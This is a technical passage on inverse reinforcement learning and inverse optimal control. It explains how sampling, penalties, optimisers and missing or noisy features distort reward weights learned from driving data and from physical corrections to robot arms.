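As an extreme case, suppose the person in the shop can go fast through a wide aisle, slowly through the wide aisle, or slowly through a narrow one. Speed is 1 for fast and −1 for slow, and clearance is 1 for the wide aisle and −1 for the narrow one. If the three runs count equally, the correlation between speed and clearance is 0.5. A sampler that offers each aisle only at its top speed omits the slow run through the wide aisle, which raises the correlation to 1.

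If the person takes the omitted run, lowering the speed weight and raising the clearance weight by the same amount raises that run's reward and leaves the rewards of both sampled runs unchanged. If the sum covers only the samples, as it does in the training objective Wu and colleagues give, the likelihood grows without limit in that direction and the speed weight gets the wrong sign. Their objective also penalizes the absolute size of the weights. A heavy enough penalty would stop the drift, but where it stops would depend on the penalty.

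Adding impossible runs to the alternatives hides the correlation between features. If the alternatives include a fast run through the narrow aisle, which the robot's speed cap forbids, speed and clearance have zero correlation across the four runs, and the standard errors look reassuring. But the person never takes the impossible run, and the fit counts this as a preference. With true weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.5 on clearance, and unlimited demonstrations, the fitted weights would be 0.14 and 1.02.

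The density of samples in each region also matters, because ten near-copies of a run count ten times in the sum. Wu and colleagues divide the feature space into bins and resample until each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. In free driving, this reduced the average distance between predicted and real trajectories on test drives from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging, the distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, but the likelihood of the real trajectories improved in both settings. Each comparison used the same demonstrations and features. Resampling cannot fill an empty bin, so it would not restore the missing run in the shop.

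Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid sampling altogether. They expand the total reward around the demonstrated run to second order in the actions, which turns the sum over alternatives into a Gaussian integral. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H|

where g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Rewards score well if the demonstration lies near a peak (small g) and the peak is steep (large negative H). In effect, the alternatives are all the small changes to the run the person made.

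This method suits demonstrators who handle each moment well but plan badly. Levine and Koltun's example is a driver who executes every turn perfectly on a poor route. In their simulated navigation task, the method recovered good rewards from such examples, while a standard maximum-entropy method did not, however many examples it had. They acknowledge that when a demonstrator did compare whole plans, their method makes no use of the alternatives considered.

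Looking only at small changes to a demonstrated run can make features seem more or less correlated than they are. When a driver is close behind another car, any extra speed near the demonstrated run reduces the gap, so the two features have a correlation close to −1, and the flat direction raises both weights together. An empty lane alongside might offer the same speed with a larger gap, which would break this relation, but changing lanes is not a small change to the run. In the shop, the opposite can happen. Small changes within one aisle can alter the speed without altering the clearance, so the features look separate, but this separation is not real if the speed cap sets the speed and the person chooses only the aisle.

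Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same drives with the same features. Their sampled alternatives gave log-likelihoods of −239 in free driving and −516 in merging, compared with −662 and −595 for the local method. They computed these likelihoods over their own samples, which favours weights fitted to those samples. The distance errors do not depend on the samples in this way. They differed little in free driving (0.21 metres with sampled alternatives and 0.23 with the local method) and more in merging (0.066 and 0.14).

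### The recovery matrix

At the peak of a reward, small changes in action barely change the total. If the demonstrator is an exact optimiser, this can determine the weights without a sum over alternatives. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) uses this to test whether part of one recorded run is enough to determine the weights. Its objective is a cost, so a positive weight penalises a feature.

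Let the run have n state variables and m actions per step, and let the engineer supply r candidate features with weights ω. A costate λₖ measures how much the remaining cost changes per unit change in the state at step k. Two conditions then hold at every step of an optimal run:

λₖ = (∂φ/∂xₖ)ᵀ ω + (∂f/∂xₖ)ᵀ λₖ₊₁

0 = (∂φ/∂uₖ)ᵀ ω + (∂f/∂uₖ)ᵀ λₖ

Here φ holds the features, f gives the next state, x is the state and u is the action. The upper condition accounts for the future effects of the state, and the lower one requires that no small change of action reduces the cost. Both are linear in the weights and the costates. Jin and colleagues eliminate every costate inside the observed window and keep only the one just after it, λ_end, which stands for everything that the person was still going to do. What remains is

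H · [ω; λ_end] = 0

where H is the recovery matrix. It has r + n columns and m rows for each observed step, and its entries come from the derivatives of the features and of the dynamics along the recorded run.

If the candidate features include the right ones, the true weights solve this equation, so the rank of H is at most r + n − 1. When the rank reaches this bound, the solutions form a single line, and the recording determines the weights up to scale. At a lower rank, another solution exists, and different weights may also fit the recorded stretch. If a second set of weights would make the whole run optimal, no window, however long, reaches the required rank. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the right features, but also more likely to allow a second set of weights that fits.

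A longer window can't lower the rank of H when ∂f/∂x is invertible. Each extra step rewrites the old final costate in terms of ω and the next costate, which multiplies H by an invertible matrix and leaves its rank unchanged. The step also adds m rows, which can't reduce the rank. But extra steps need not raise the rank either. For example, a robot that stands still at its goal can be optimal for hours without revealing anything about its weights.

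Jin and colleagues divide the second-smallest singular value of H by the smallest instead of computing the rank directly, to allow for noise in real data. A large ratio means that one direction nearly solves the equation and no other comes close. They accept the window when the ratio exceeds a threshold, usually 100.

In a linear example with two state variables and one action, the costs x₁², x₂² and u² have true weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. The recovery matrix needs at least four steps of data to have enough rows to determine these weights. In a noise-free simulation, it gave the right weights after about 20 steps wherever the window began. Earlier methods, which leave out the costate after the window, needed 25 steps when the window began at step 1 and 60 when it began at step 3. When it began at step 6 or later, they settled on weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the window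 reached the end of the run. The negative weight on x₂² makes the simulated agent appear to like a feature it strongly dislikes.

The system's matrices show why late windows are so poor. Under the optimal control, one component of the motion shrinks to about 2% of its size at each step, and the other shrinks to 79% and changes sign. After a few steps almost only the slower component is left, so the state moves along a single line, and x₁², x₂² and u² fall together by 37% per step. These data alone would leave the rank of H too low by one. Recovery from a window that begins at step 54 must depend on traces of other motion that no physical sensor would detect, because the state has already shrunk to a few millionths of its original size.

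The other example, a simulated two-joint arm, includes sensor noise. The arm makes a one-second movement in 2,000 steps, and its cost function is 0.6 times the squared torque at one joint plus 0.4 times the squared torque at the other. Counting rows gives a minimum of three steps, but with noise of standard deviation 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, the method needed an average of 65, 101 and 289 steps. The relative error in the weights stayed below 0.2%.

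Jin and colleagues then added the cubes and fourth powers of the torques as irrelevant candidates. At the middle noise level, the average window grew from 101 steps with two features to 414 with six, though the row count requires only five, and the error rose from 0.17% to 0.32%. Over a short window a torque barely changes, so its square, cube and fourth power all change almost in proportion. A longer window lets the torque vary enough to separate them. The test is still easy in other respects, since the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the dynamics are known. *Derivation of the recovery matrix for continuous-time inverse optimal control problems* (Borum, 2024) extends the matrix to continuous time.

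### Starting states and persistent excitation

Engineers who estimate a machine's behaviour from its inputs and outputs need the inputs to be persistently exciting, meaning varied enough to reveal every part of that behaviour. Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, apply this idea to learning costs. In their problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. The cost of the actions is known, which fixes the scale. The unknowns are a symmetric matrix Q, which gives the quadratic cost of the state, and a vector q, which gives the linear cost.

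The input here is the starting state. Zhang and Ringh require that, in every direction from the origin, there is some point that the starting state has a positive probability of being near, however small the distance. This makes the covariance matrix of the starting states positive definite, so no combination of state variables is constant across starts. Under the optimal control, different states lead to different next states at every step, so the spread persists. Zhang and Ringh also require the longest runs to have more steps than there are state variables.

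For a shop robot whose state is its sideways position and its forward speed, this means starting on both sides of the aisle's centre, at speeds both above and below the reference value, without always pairing the left side with high speed. Starting every run at rest at the loading bay would violate the condition however many runs the person steered, and so would starting at various speeds but always on the centre line. Jin and colleagues recovered their arm's weights even though it always started from the same pose, because they estimated only two numbers, rather than the 14 that Q and q contain with four state variables.

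Varied starts show how the person reacts to every state, but the reaction may not determine the cost. In a finite task, the optimal reaction changes as the end approaches, and Zhang and Ringh prove that the whole sequence of reactions determines Q and q. In a task that runs indefinitely, the optimal reaction is constant. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) characterises when two state costs produce the same constant reaction, which is essentially when the difference between the two long-run costs lies in directions that the action can't affect within a step.

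Jin and colleagues' linear example illustrates this when its horizon is infinite. Lowering the weight on x₂² from 0.845 to 0.545 and adding a cost of 0.6x₁x₂ leaves the optimal control unchanged from every starting state. The ambiguity disappears if x₁x₂ is not a candidate feature. Restricting the form of the cost can therefore determine weights that demonstrations could not, however varied their starting states. For continuous-time tasks of finite length, *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives an index for a cost of restricted form. When the index is positive, noise-free optimal runs fit only one such cost at a given scale.

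## How credit is divided and signs go wrong, with cases from driving data

Where the log-likelihood is flat or nearly flat, the demonstrations do little to determine the weights, which depend instead on the penalty, the starting values and the optimiser. Missing or badly measured features cause other errors, and collecting more demonstrations does not remove them.

### Penalties

An L2 penalty subtracts from the log-likelihood a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

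In the altered shop, where speed exceeds clearance by 0.2 in every aisle, the demonstrations determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.8. The sum of the squared weights is 0.32 if each feature gets 0.4 and 0.64 if one feature gets everything, so even a tiny L2 penalty splits the weight equally. With ten duplicate features, each would get 0.08, and someone reading the weights one at a time might dismiss all ten as unimportant.

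The absolute values add up to 0.8 for every split without a negative weight, so an L1 penalty doesn't favor any of these splits unless the features differ. If the engineer records clearance in a smaller unit, which doubles all its numbers, a clearance weight of 0.4 has the same effect as a speed weight of 0.8 and adds half as much to the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty therefore puts all the weight on clearance. The L2 penalty gives 0.16 to speed and 0.32 to clearance, and the 0.32 has the same effect as 0.64 in the old unit. Under L2, the change of unit raises clearance's share of the credit from half to four fifths, although the person steered in exactly the same way.

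With a correlation of 0.95 and 50 demonstrations, the data do contain some information about how the weight is split between the two features. An L2 penalty with λ = 1.25 adds a curvature of 2.5 in every direction, equal to the curvature from the demonstrations along the difference of the weights. The estimated difference therefore shrinks by half, while the sum shrinks by only 2.5%. This shrinkage is worthwhile for the usual demonstrator, with true weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.5 on clearance, because it lowers the chance of a negative speed weight from 25% to 7% and that of a negative clearance weight from 13% to 3%.

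The same penalty works less well for a demonstrator who slightly dislikes speed. With true weights of −0.2 and 1.0, it gives average estimates of 0.09 and 0.69, and it raises the chance of estimating a positive speed weight from 33% to 65%. The L2 penalty pulls the weights of positively correlated features towards each other, which helps only if the person's true weights are similar.

An L1 penalty with λ = 10 gives the usual demonstrator a speed weight of exactly zero in about 33% of samples and a clearance weight of exactly zero in about 19%. At a correlation of 0.99, only one of the two features has a nonzero weight in about 77% of samples. Negative weights almost disappear, but which feature keeps its weight differs from one sample to the next, so a zero weight is poor evidence that the person doesn't care about the feature.

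### Starting values and optimisers

Without a penalty, plain gradient ascent changes the weights by a small multiple of the gradient at each step. If a direction v is exactly flat, every alternative in a scene has the same value of v·f, so the demonstrated and expected values of v·f are equal. The gradient then has no component along v, so the weights' component along v stays at its initial value.

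In the altered shop, a program that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 0.4. If it starts with a speed weight of 1 and a clearance weight of 0, the difference between them stays at 1, so it ends with a speed weight of 0.9 and a clearance weight of −0.1. The clearance weight is negative although nothing in the demonstrations suggests that the person dislikes clearance.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Two weights whose gradients keep a constant ratio therefore move by equal amounts, even if one gradient is larger. With clearance in the smaller unit, the two gradients are in the ratio 1 to 2. Plain gradient ascent moves the weights in that same ratio, which leaves their position along the flat direction unchanged, while Adam moves them equally and so shifts them along it. The table gives the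 end points if each method runs until it has matched the demonstrated features.

| Method | Same units: speed, clearance | Clearance numbers doubled: speed, clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Very small L2 penalty | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.32 |
| Very small L1 penalty | any split with no negative weight | 0, 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent from 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.32 |
| Gradient ascent from 1, 0 | 0.90, −0.10 | 0.96, −0.08 |
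| Adam from 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| Adam from 1, 0 | 0.90, −0.10 | 0.93, −0.07 |

All the entries in a column predict the same choices in these aisles.

When two features are almost collinear, plain gradient ascent can still separate their weights, but only slowly. With 50 demonstrations and a correlation of 0.95, the curvature is 97.5 along the sum of the weights and 2.5 along their difference. After 20 steps of size 0.01, the sum is right, but 60% of the initial error in the difference remains. The likelihood has almost stopped rising by then, so an engineer watching it might well stop there.

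An L2 penalty gives the objective a single peak, which in principle removes the dependence on the starting point. With a small penalty, though, this dependence fades very slowly. With λ = 0.01 and 200 steps of size 0.05, plain gradient ascent would remove only 18% of an initial error along an exactly flat direction.

### A feature that is missing

So far the engineer has used the right features. Now suppose the person in the shop mildly dislikes speed (weight −0.2) and strongly prefers smooth floors (weight 0.8). Smooth aisles tend to be faster, with a correlation of 0.5 between smoothness and speed, and the engineer has no feature for the floor.

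Linear regression shows the effect most simply. Let the person rate each run with a number y, equal to its reward plus random error:

y = −0.2 × speed + 0.8 × smoothness + error

Both features have variance 1. A regression of y on speed alone estimates the covariance of speed with y, divided by the variance of speed:

−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

The estimated speed weight has the right size but the wrong sign, and more data only narrows the estimate around 0.2. The standard error would be 0.14 after 50 demonstrations and 0.014 after 5,000. At 5,000, the estimate would be about 14 standard errors above zero, so the engineer would have strong statistical grounds to trust it.

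When a feature is left out, the error in each included feature's weight is the missing weight times a coefficient, which comes from regressing the missing feature on all the included ones. Collinearity can make these coefficients large. Suppose that smoothness is missing and has a true weight of 0.8, that its correlation is 0.5 with speed and 0.3 with clearance, and that speed and clearance have their usual correlation of 0.95. The coefficients are then 2.2 for speed and −1.8 for clearance, so true weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.5 on clearance would become 2.06 and −0.94. Speed and clearance are only moderately correlated with smoothness, but the difference between them tracks it fairly well, and the regression uses that difference as a substitute.

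The missing feature can be as ordinary as traffic. In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for 42 drivers in Michigan from recordings of them following another car. They divided speed and distance into five ranges each and gave each of the 25 combinations its own weight, so they did not have to split credit between a speed weight and a distance weight. The drivers fell into four groups, one of which appeared to prefer low speeds and short distances. Sheng and colleagues say drivers usually do this in heavy traffic. Their features include nothing about traffic, so the weights may reflect the roads these drivers used as much as their preferences.

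### A feature measured with noise

Suppose next that the person cares only about clearance, with a weight of 1, and is indifferent to speed. The robot's sensors measure speed exactly but add an independent error with variance 0.25 to clearance. A regression of y on measured clearance and speed solves two equations, one for each feature:

1.25 a + 0.95 b = 1

0.95 a + b = 0.95

Here a is the weight on measured clearance and b the weight on speed. The left sides contain the variances and covariances of the measured features, and the right sides contain their covariances with y. The solution is

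a = 0.0975 / 0.3475 = 0.28

b = 0.2375 / 0.3475 = 0.68

Speed gets most of the credit although the person doesn't care about it. Once speed is known, only 0.0975 of the variance of true clearance remains unexplained, while the noise adds 0.25. True clearance therefore accounts for only 28% of the variance in measured clearance that speed doesn't explain, and the weight on clearance falls to 28% of its true value. Without speed in the model, the weight would be 1/1.25, or 80%, of its true value.

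Even a noise variance of 0.05 would give estimated weights of 0.66 and 0.32. If the person disliked speed, with a true weight of −0.3, the noise variance of 0.25 would give an estimated speed weight of 0.38. More demonstrations cannot correct this, because they contain the same proportion of noise. Averaging several measurements of each run would help, and so would a better sensor.

### How far this carries over to the maximum-entropy model

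A maximum-entropy model is fitted to choices rather than ratings, but the equations are identical when a scene offers a very large number of alternatives whose features follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix C. Multiplying that distribution by exp(w·f) moves its mean by Cw and leaves its covariance unchanged. The fit chooses weights that move the averages of the recorded features as far as the person's choices do. For the missing floor, the person's choices raise average speed by −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and a speed weight of 0.2 does the same. For the noisy clearance, the person's choices raise average measured clearance by 1 and average speed by 0.95, which gives the two equations above.

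For other distributions, the regression results hold approximately when the weights are small, with the covariances taken within each scene.

When each scene offers only a few alternatives, the fitted weights also differ from those regression would give. Suppose each scene offers two runs, one with a speed of 1 and the other −1, and smoothness is also 1 for one run and −1 for the other. If the faster run is also the smoother one three times out of four, the correlation is 0.5, and the fitted speed weight is 0.22 instead of the 0.20 from regression. If speed and smoothness are uncorrelated, regression would recover −0.2 exactly, but the choice model gives −0.11. Without a feature for the floor's smoothness, the model can account for choices the person makes because of the floor only as inconsistency, which it can represent only with smaller weights. For noisy clearance in pairwise choices,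 this shrinkage is about 3%, and the weights become 0.27 and 0.67.

The bias also depends on which features the noise affects. The demonstrated features enter the log-likelihood only through the linear term w·f_demo, so noise averages out over many demonstrations if it has mean zero in each feature and affects only the recorded run, not the alternatives. Errors in a robot's map of customers and shelves distort the clearance of every aisle in the scene, so they produce the full bias.

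Noise in the recording alone can still distort the weights if the features are not linear in the measurements. A smooth drive recorded with jittery positions has a large average absolute jerk, because errors in either direction count as jerk. Huang and colleagues had this problem with highway data that they describe as full of observation noise. Their computer-generated alternatives were smooth curves, which could hardly match the jerk of the recorded human trajectories. Without a correction, the fit would have tended to reward jerk. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced each human trajectory with a smooth curve that has the same initial state and end condition, which removes the mismatch but also any real jerk the driver caused.

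### Drivers' motives on a Californian highway

Huang and colleagues also see courtesy in the driver on US Highway 101 who changed lanes to overtake. The driver moved right, where moving left would have forced the car behind to brake. Because the learned weight on other cars' braking is high, they conclude that this driver "opposes imposing influence on others".

Several pairs of features in this model are likely to be correlated among the candidate trajectories. The front-risk feature is the exponential of minus the time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by speed. Within one lane, a faster candidate also ends up closer to the car ahead, which strengthens the correlation. Suppose both features are standardised and their correlation is 0.95. A speed weight of 1.0 with a front-risk weight of −1.2 describes a driver who likes speed and dislikes following closely. Weights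 of 0.1 and −0.3 describe a driver who is nearly indifferent to both. The two sets predict similar choices, because an increase in speed brings an almost equal increase in risk and the weights sum to −0.2 in both sets.

The evidence for courtesy has a similar weakness. Pulling in just ahead of another car forces it to brake and also raises the rear-risk feature, which measures how closely that car follows. A driver who only wants to avoid being hit from behind would make many of the same choices as a courteous one, and an L2 penalty would split the weight between courtesy and rear risk.

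The set-up makes such sharing plausible. Each driver has 35 training scenes for seven free weights. The starting weights are random and close to zero, and the L2 penalty also pulls towards zero. Huang and colleagues divide every feature by its largest value in the data so that it lies between 0 and 1, which means a single extreme trajectory can shrink all the other values of a feature. Suppose that two such features have a standard deviation of 0.1 among the candidates in each scene and a correlation of 0.95. The 35 scenes then contribute a curvature of 0.0175 along the difference of their weights, while the penalty with λ = 0.01 contributes 0.02. More than half of the information about the split would therefore come from the penalty, even though it looks very small.

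A grid search set the size of this penalty, the learning rate and the number of training passes, using the average likelihood of the demonstrations from ten drivers. That likelihood barely changes with how weight is split between near-duplicate features, so it cannot be used to find the settings that give the right split.

Fixing the collision weight at −10 adds a smaller uncertainty. If a driver's true weight were −4, the other weights would shift as if the model had left out a feature with a weight of 6. Candidates that crash into the car ahead also have a high front risk, so the front-risk weight would rise, and the driver would seem less worried about close following than they are.

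Huang and colleagues test prediction, measuring error as the distance between the real end point and the nearest end point among the three most probable candidates. In one experiment, removing the feature for other cars' braking raises the average error in test scenes from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for individual rewards, and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for one reward shared by all drivers. This is good evidence that the feature carries information that the others lack, but it does not show that any driver's weight on it is right, or that the driver's motive is consideration for others.

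The test scenes are also less independent than they seem. Each driver is on the recorded stretch for about 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut this into 50 five-second pieces. The pieces total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily, and a random split into 35 training and 15 test pieces puts much of the same driving in both sets. The overlap also means that the 35 demonstrations contain less information about the weights than 35 separate drives would.

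Huang and colleagues also fitted the rewards using a simple forecasting model for the surrounding cars instead of recorded positions, which makes the risk features less accurate. When they tested both sets of individual rewards with the forecasting model, the errors were almost the same, at 2.35 metres for rewards learned with forecasts and 2.32 for those learned from recordings. Rewards shared by all drivers did worse when learned with forecasts, with an error of 3.16 metres compared with 2.72. By the regression argument, noisier risk features should shift credit to speed. The paper does not report whether the weights moved, and this can't be inferred from the errors for individual drivers. It also does not report standard errors for the weights, correlations among the features, or refits from other starting values or other halves of the data.

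A later study from the same group, *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), used far more data, fitting one reward to 10,564 pieces of city driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. If each piece were as informative as a demonstration in the shop, the standard error of a weight would be only 0.03 even with a correlation of 0.95. The remaining error would come mainly from missing or noisy features, which more data doesn't reduce. Like the earlier study, this one combines a speed feature with a headway feature that contains speed, and uses Adam with an L2 penalty.

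It also compares ways of choosing the weights. An expert's hand-tuned weights gave clearly worse plans than learned ones, so the data do determine some combinations of weights that matter. A maximum-margin method, which chooses weights that score the human trajectory above the alternatives, did almost as well as maximum entropy. The two methods could perform this similarly with different individual weights, and the paper does not list the weights of either.

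### Lane changes on German motorways

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested learned rewards more strictly by letting the fitted model drive. They wanted to know whether the model behaves as people do, because a self-driving car's controller may rely on such a model to predict how people will respond. They rebuilt a driver model that an earlier controller had used and fitted it to lane changes in the HighD dataset, which drones recorded over German motorways.

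The reward has four features. One is the squared difference between the car's speed and a desired speed, two describe the car's position relative to the lane centre and the road edges, and one is a cost for being close to another vehicle. Siebinga and colleagues fitted the weights with Levine and Koltun's local method, which uses only small changes to the recorded run. They included only lane changes to the left. German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and no feature represents that rule, so lane changes to the right would have added behaviour that the reward could not explain.

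Nobody knows the drivers' desired speeds. Some of the roads have no speed limit, and the dataset does not always give the limit where there is one. Siebinga and colleagues therefore took each driver's desired speed to be the highest speed the car reached during its recording, which lasts about 14 seconds on average.

The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of 5,581 lane changes and gave no weights for them. The local log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a determinant, which is undefined if the determinant is negative. The determinant can become negative when the optimiser makes the weight on the speed feature positive, which would reward a driver for deviating from the desired speed. In 97% of the failures, the gradient at the initial weights pointed towards a higher speed weight, and its speed component was at least ten times as large as any other. None of 100 randomly chosen successful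 fits had this pattern.

Siebinga and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A feature based on deviation from the highest observed speed may be unsuitable for real traffic, or the fits might have succeeded if the procedure had forced the speed weight to be negative. They leave deciding between the two to future work.

A simplified calculation supports the suspicion about the speed feature. Take a single time step with speed as the action, as in their fitting procedure, and only the speed feature, with weight θ. If the car is d metres per second below its desired speed, the local log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

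θd² + ½ log(−2θ)

The likelihood exists only for negative θ and peaks at θ = −1/(2d²), where d is the typical gap between the car's speed and its own maximum. A car that typically travels 2 metres per second below its maximum would get a weight of −0.125, and one that stays within 0.2 metres per second of it would get −12.5. The weight therefore mostly reflects how much the car's speed varied over a few seconds, so a driver who accelerates steadily to overtake appears to care little about speed.

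The calculation also suggests a less dramatic reading of the 97%. If the optimiser starts at −1 and d is 2, the gradient points upwards, towards the best weight of −0.125, and a step that is too long goes past zero, where the formula breaks down. The gradient can therefore point upwards at the initial weights even when the best weight is negative and small. This is only a plausible account, because the full model has more features and time steps, but a badly chosen target speed could explain the failures without any collinearity.

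Collinearity may contribute too. The procedure cuts each recording into 0.2-second pieces, and the features can hardly vary independently over such a short time. But Siebinga and colleagues do not report correlations or the curvature of the likelihood, and their results do not prove that collinearity caused the failures.

Each of the 3,279 fitted models then started from the same position in the scene it had learned from, and was given the exact future path of every neighbouring vehicle. Every driver in the recordings had changed lanes safely.

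| Behaviour of the fitted model | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The models that did change lanes changed later than the human drivers. When they crossed the line, their average inverse time to collision (closing speed divided by gap) was 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the humans.

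Siebinga and colleagues examined a random selection of these runs to find out why they went wrong. The collision feature has a fixed size and depends only on the distance to other vehicles. A person who moves into a busy left lane enters the penalized area around the cars there, and the given features can explain this only with a low collision weight. When the model drives in the same scene with that weight, moving left would still lower its reward, so it stays in its lane, approaches the slower vehicle ahead and hits it. Siebinga and colleagues stress that the flaw is in the reward function, but add that learning the weights can "actively make it worse", since hand-picked weights would probably have produced only badly timed lane changes.

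This is the missing-feature error in real driving data. The drivers probably cared about how quickly they were closing in on the truck ahead, and much less about a car alongside at the same speed. Distance alone does not distinguish the two situations, so the weight on distance also reflects the drivers' indifference to the car alongside. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing the distance feature with one based on time to collision. They used only one lane change for each model, but expect that more data would help only slightly. Some failures also occur because the model plans only 0.2 seconds ahead, which is too short for overtaking a truck to bring any benefit, whatever the weights.

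These results are compatible with the small prediction errors in the Californian study because the two studies test the reward differently. Huang and colleagues use it to choose among about 30 generated trajectories, most of which are reasonable, and count the best of three guesses. Siebinga and colleagues use it to control the car. They point out that a trajectory that hits a car in the next lane may stay very close to the human's path, so an average distance error would miss the crash.

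### Weights that stayed near 1

*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports learned weights that barely differ from one another. It models cars at two American intersections without traffic lights. A neural network proposes how each car will move, and an optimisation step then refines the proposal to reduce a cost with four weighted terms, for distance from the goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety. Training reduces the distance between the resulting path and the recorded one rather than fitting a maximum-entropy model, but a flat direction in the training loss has the same consequences as a flat direction in a likelihood.

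All four weights started at 1. After training, they ranged from 0.991 to 1.007 at one intersection and from 0.991 to 1.019 at the other. Chen and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which already puts the four cost terms on a comparable small scale, so equal weights are close to the best trade-off and changing any single weight brings no benefit.

Normalisation makes 1 a sensible starting value for the weights, but it doesn't imply that drivers care equally about all four terms. In the shop example, both features have variance 1, yet the weights are 0.3 and 0.5. Changing a weight would also bring no benefit if the change were along a flat direction.

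In this model, different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. Multiplying the whole cost by a constant does not change which path has the lowest cost, and Chen and colleagues say that the weights' proportions matter more than their absolute sizes. The network also gives each car its own positive factor, which multiplies the safety term. Doubling the safety weight and halving all these factors leaves every car's cost unchanged, so the learned safety weight of 0.998 cannot be interpreted on its own.

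The training procedure could also explain this. The learning rate is 0.0001, and with an optimiser like Adam, whose steps are about as large as the learning rate, moving a weight from 1 to 0.9 would take about 1,000 steps in a consistent direction. The network can also adjust its proposals to compensate for poor weights. When Chen and colleagues removed the smoothness and efficiency terms, the average position error rose by only 9% at one intersection and 10% at the other, and the final position error by 20% and 28%. Moving the weights from 1 to 0 therefore changes the loss, but small changes around 1 may well make almost no difference.

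Chen and colleagues find more variation in the individual safety factors. Faster cars tend to have smaller factors, which they interpret as a more aggressive style. But the speeds and accelerations they compare with the factors come from the same one second of driving that the network receives as input. The pattern shows that the network's output depends on speed. Showing that the factors measure drivers' concern for safety would require independent evidence about the drivers.

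Repeating the training with initial weights of 0.5 and 2 would better distinguish these explanations. If normalisation has made equal weights best, and the loss is curved enough for training to find them, the proportions should end up near 1 from either start. Chen and colleagues ran their experiment three times, but all the weights they report started from 1.

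## Physical corrections that change several features at once

Most of the evidence so far has been complete runs. A person can also correct a robot arm during a run by pushing it away from a path they dislike. People find it hard to push a seven-joint arm without changing several features of its motion at once, so a learning rule that treats every change as deliberate will adjust weights that the person wanted to leave alone.

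### From a push to new weights

A conventional controller treats a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves like a spring attached to its planned path, so it gives way while someone pushes and returns to the same path when they let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that a push is also evidence about the person's reward, because people usually intervene when the robot is doing the task incorrectly.

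Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the method in full. The robot first converts the push into a whole trajectory:

τ_H = τ_R + μA⁻¹U

Here τ_R is the planned trajectory, U is the push at the moment it happened and zero at all other moments, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours. Without these ties only the touched point would move, but with them the path bends smoothly while its two ends stay in place. The robot takes τ_H to be the trajectory the person would have preferred, and changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features:

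new w = w + α(f(τ_H) − f(τ_R))

It then replans with the new weights and finishes the task on the new path.

The update looks like the maximum-entropy gradient, with the features of the robot's plan in place of the expected features. Losey and colleagues start from a maximum-entropy model that penalizes trajectories far from the robot's path. Summing over all trajectories would take too long during a push, so they approximate the sum using the reward of the planned trajectory. The log-likelihood then becomes w·(f(τ_H) − f(τ_R)) plus a term that does not contain the weights.

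That expression is linear in w, so it has no curvature. All the curvature comes from a Gaussian prior centered on the starting weights, and that curvature is the same in every direction. The update therefore ignores which features tend to vary together, and a single push changes the weight of every feature it affected.

### One push on a cup

Suppose the arm is carrying a cup to a table, and its two features are the cup's average height above the table and its average distance from the person, both in metres. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and 0.2 on distance, so it slightly prefers to keep away from the person. The person thinks the cup is too high and pushes it down. This lowers the path by 0.20 m, as intended, but also brings it 0.05 m nearer the person by accident. With a step size of 5, the new weights are

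height: 0 + 5 × (−0.20) = −1.00

distance: 0.2 + 5 × (−0.05) = −0.05

The height weight has moved as the person wanted, but the distance weight now has the wrong sign, so the robot will prefer to pass closer to the person for the rest of the run. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. The person has to undo it with another push, which may have side effects of its own.

Both features here are relevant and the robot measures them exactly, so this error has a different cause from the errors in the driving data, which came from missing and noisy features.

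### Changing one weight at a time

In 2018, Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed a rule for physical corrections that change several features at once, and Losey and colleagues develop it further. The rule assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, though that feature may differ from one moment to the next.

To choose the feature, the robot would ideally compute Jᵢ, the shift in the features of its best path if weight i alone changed. If the person is trying to correct weight i, the observed change in features, Δf, should lie along Jᵢ, so the robot would pick the i with the largest |Jᵢ·Δf|. Computing Jᵢ during a push is too slow, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing weight i mainly changes feature i. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. After the push on the cup, the weights would be −1.00 on height and 0.2 on distance,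 as the person wanted.

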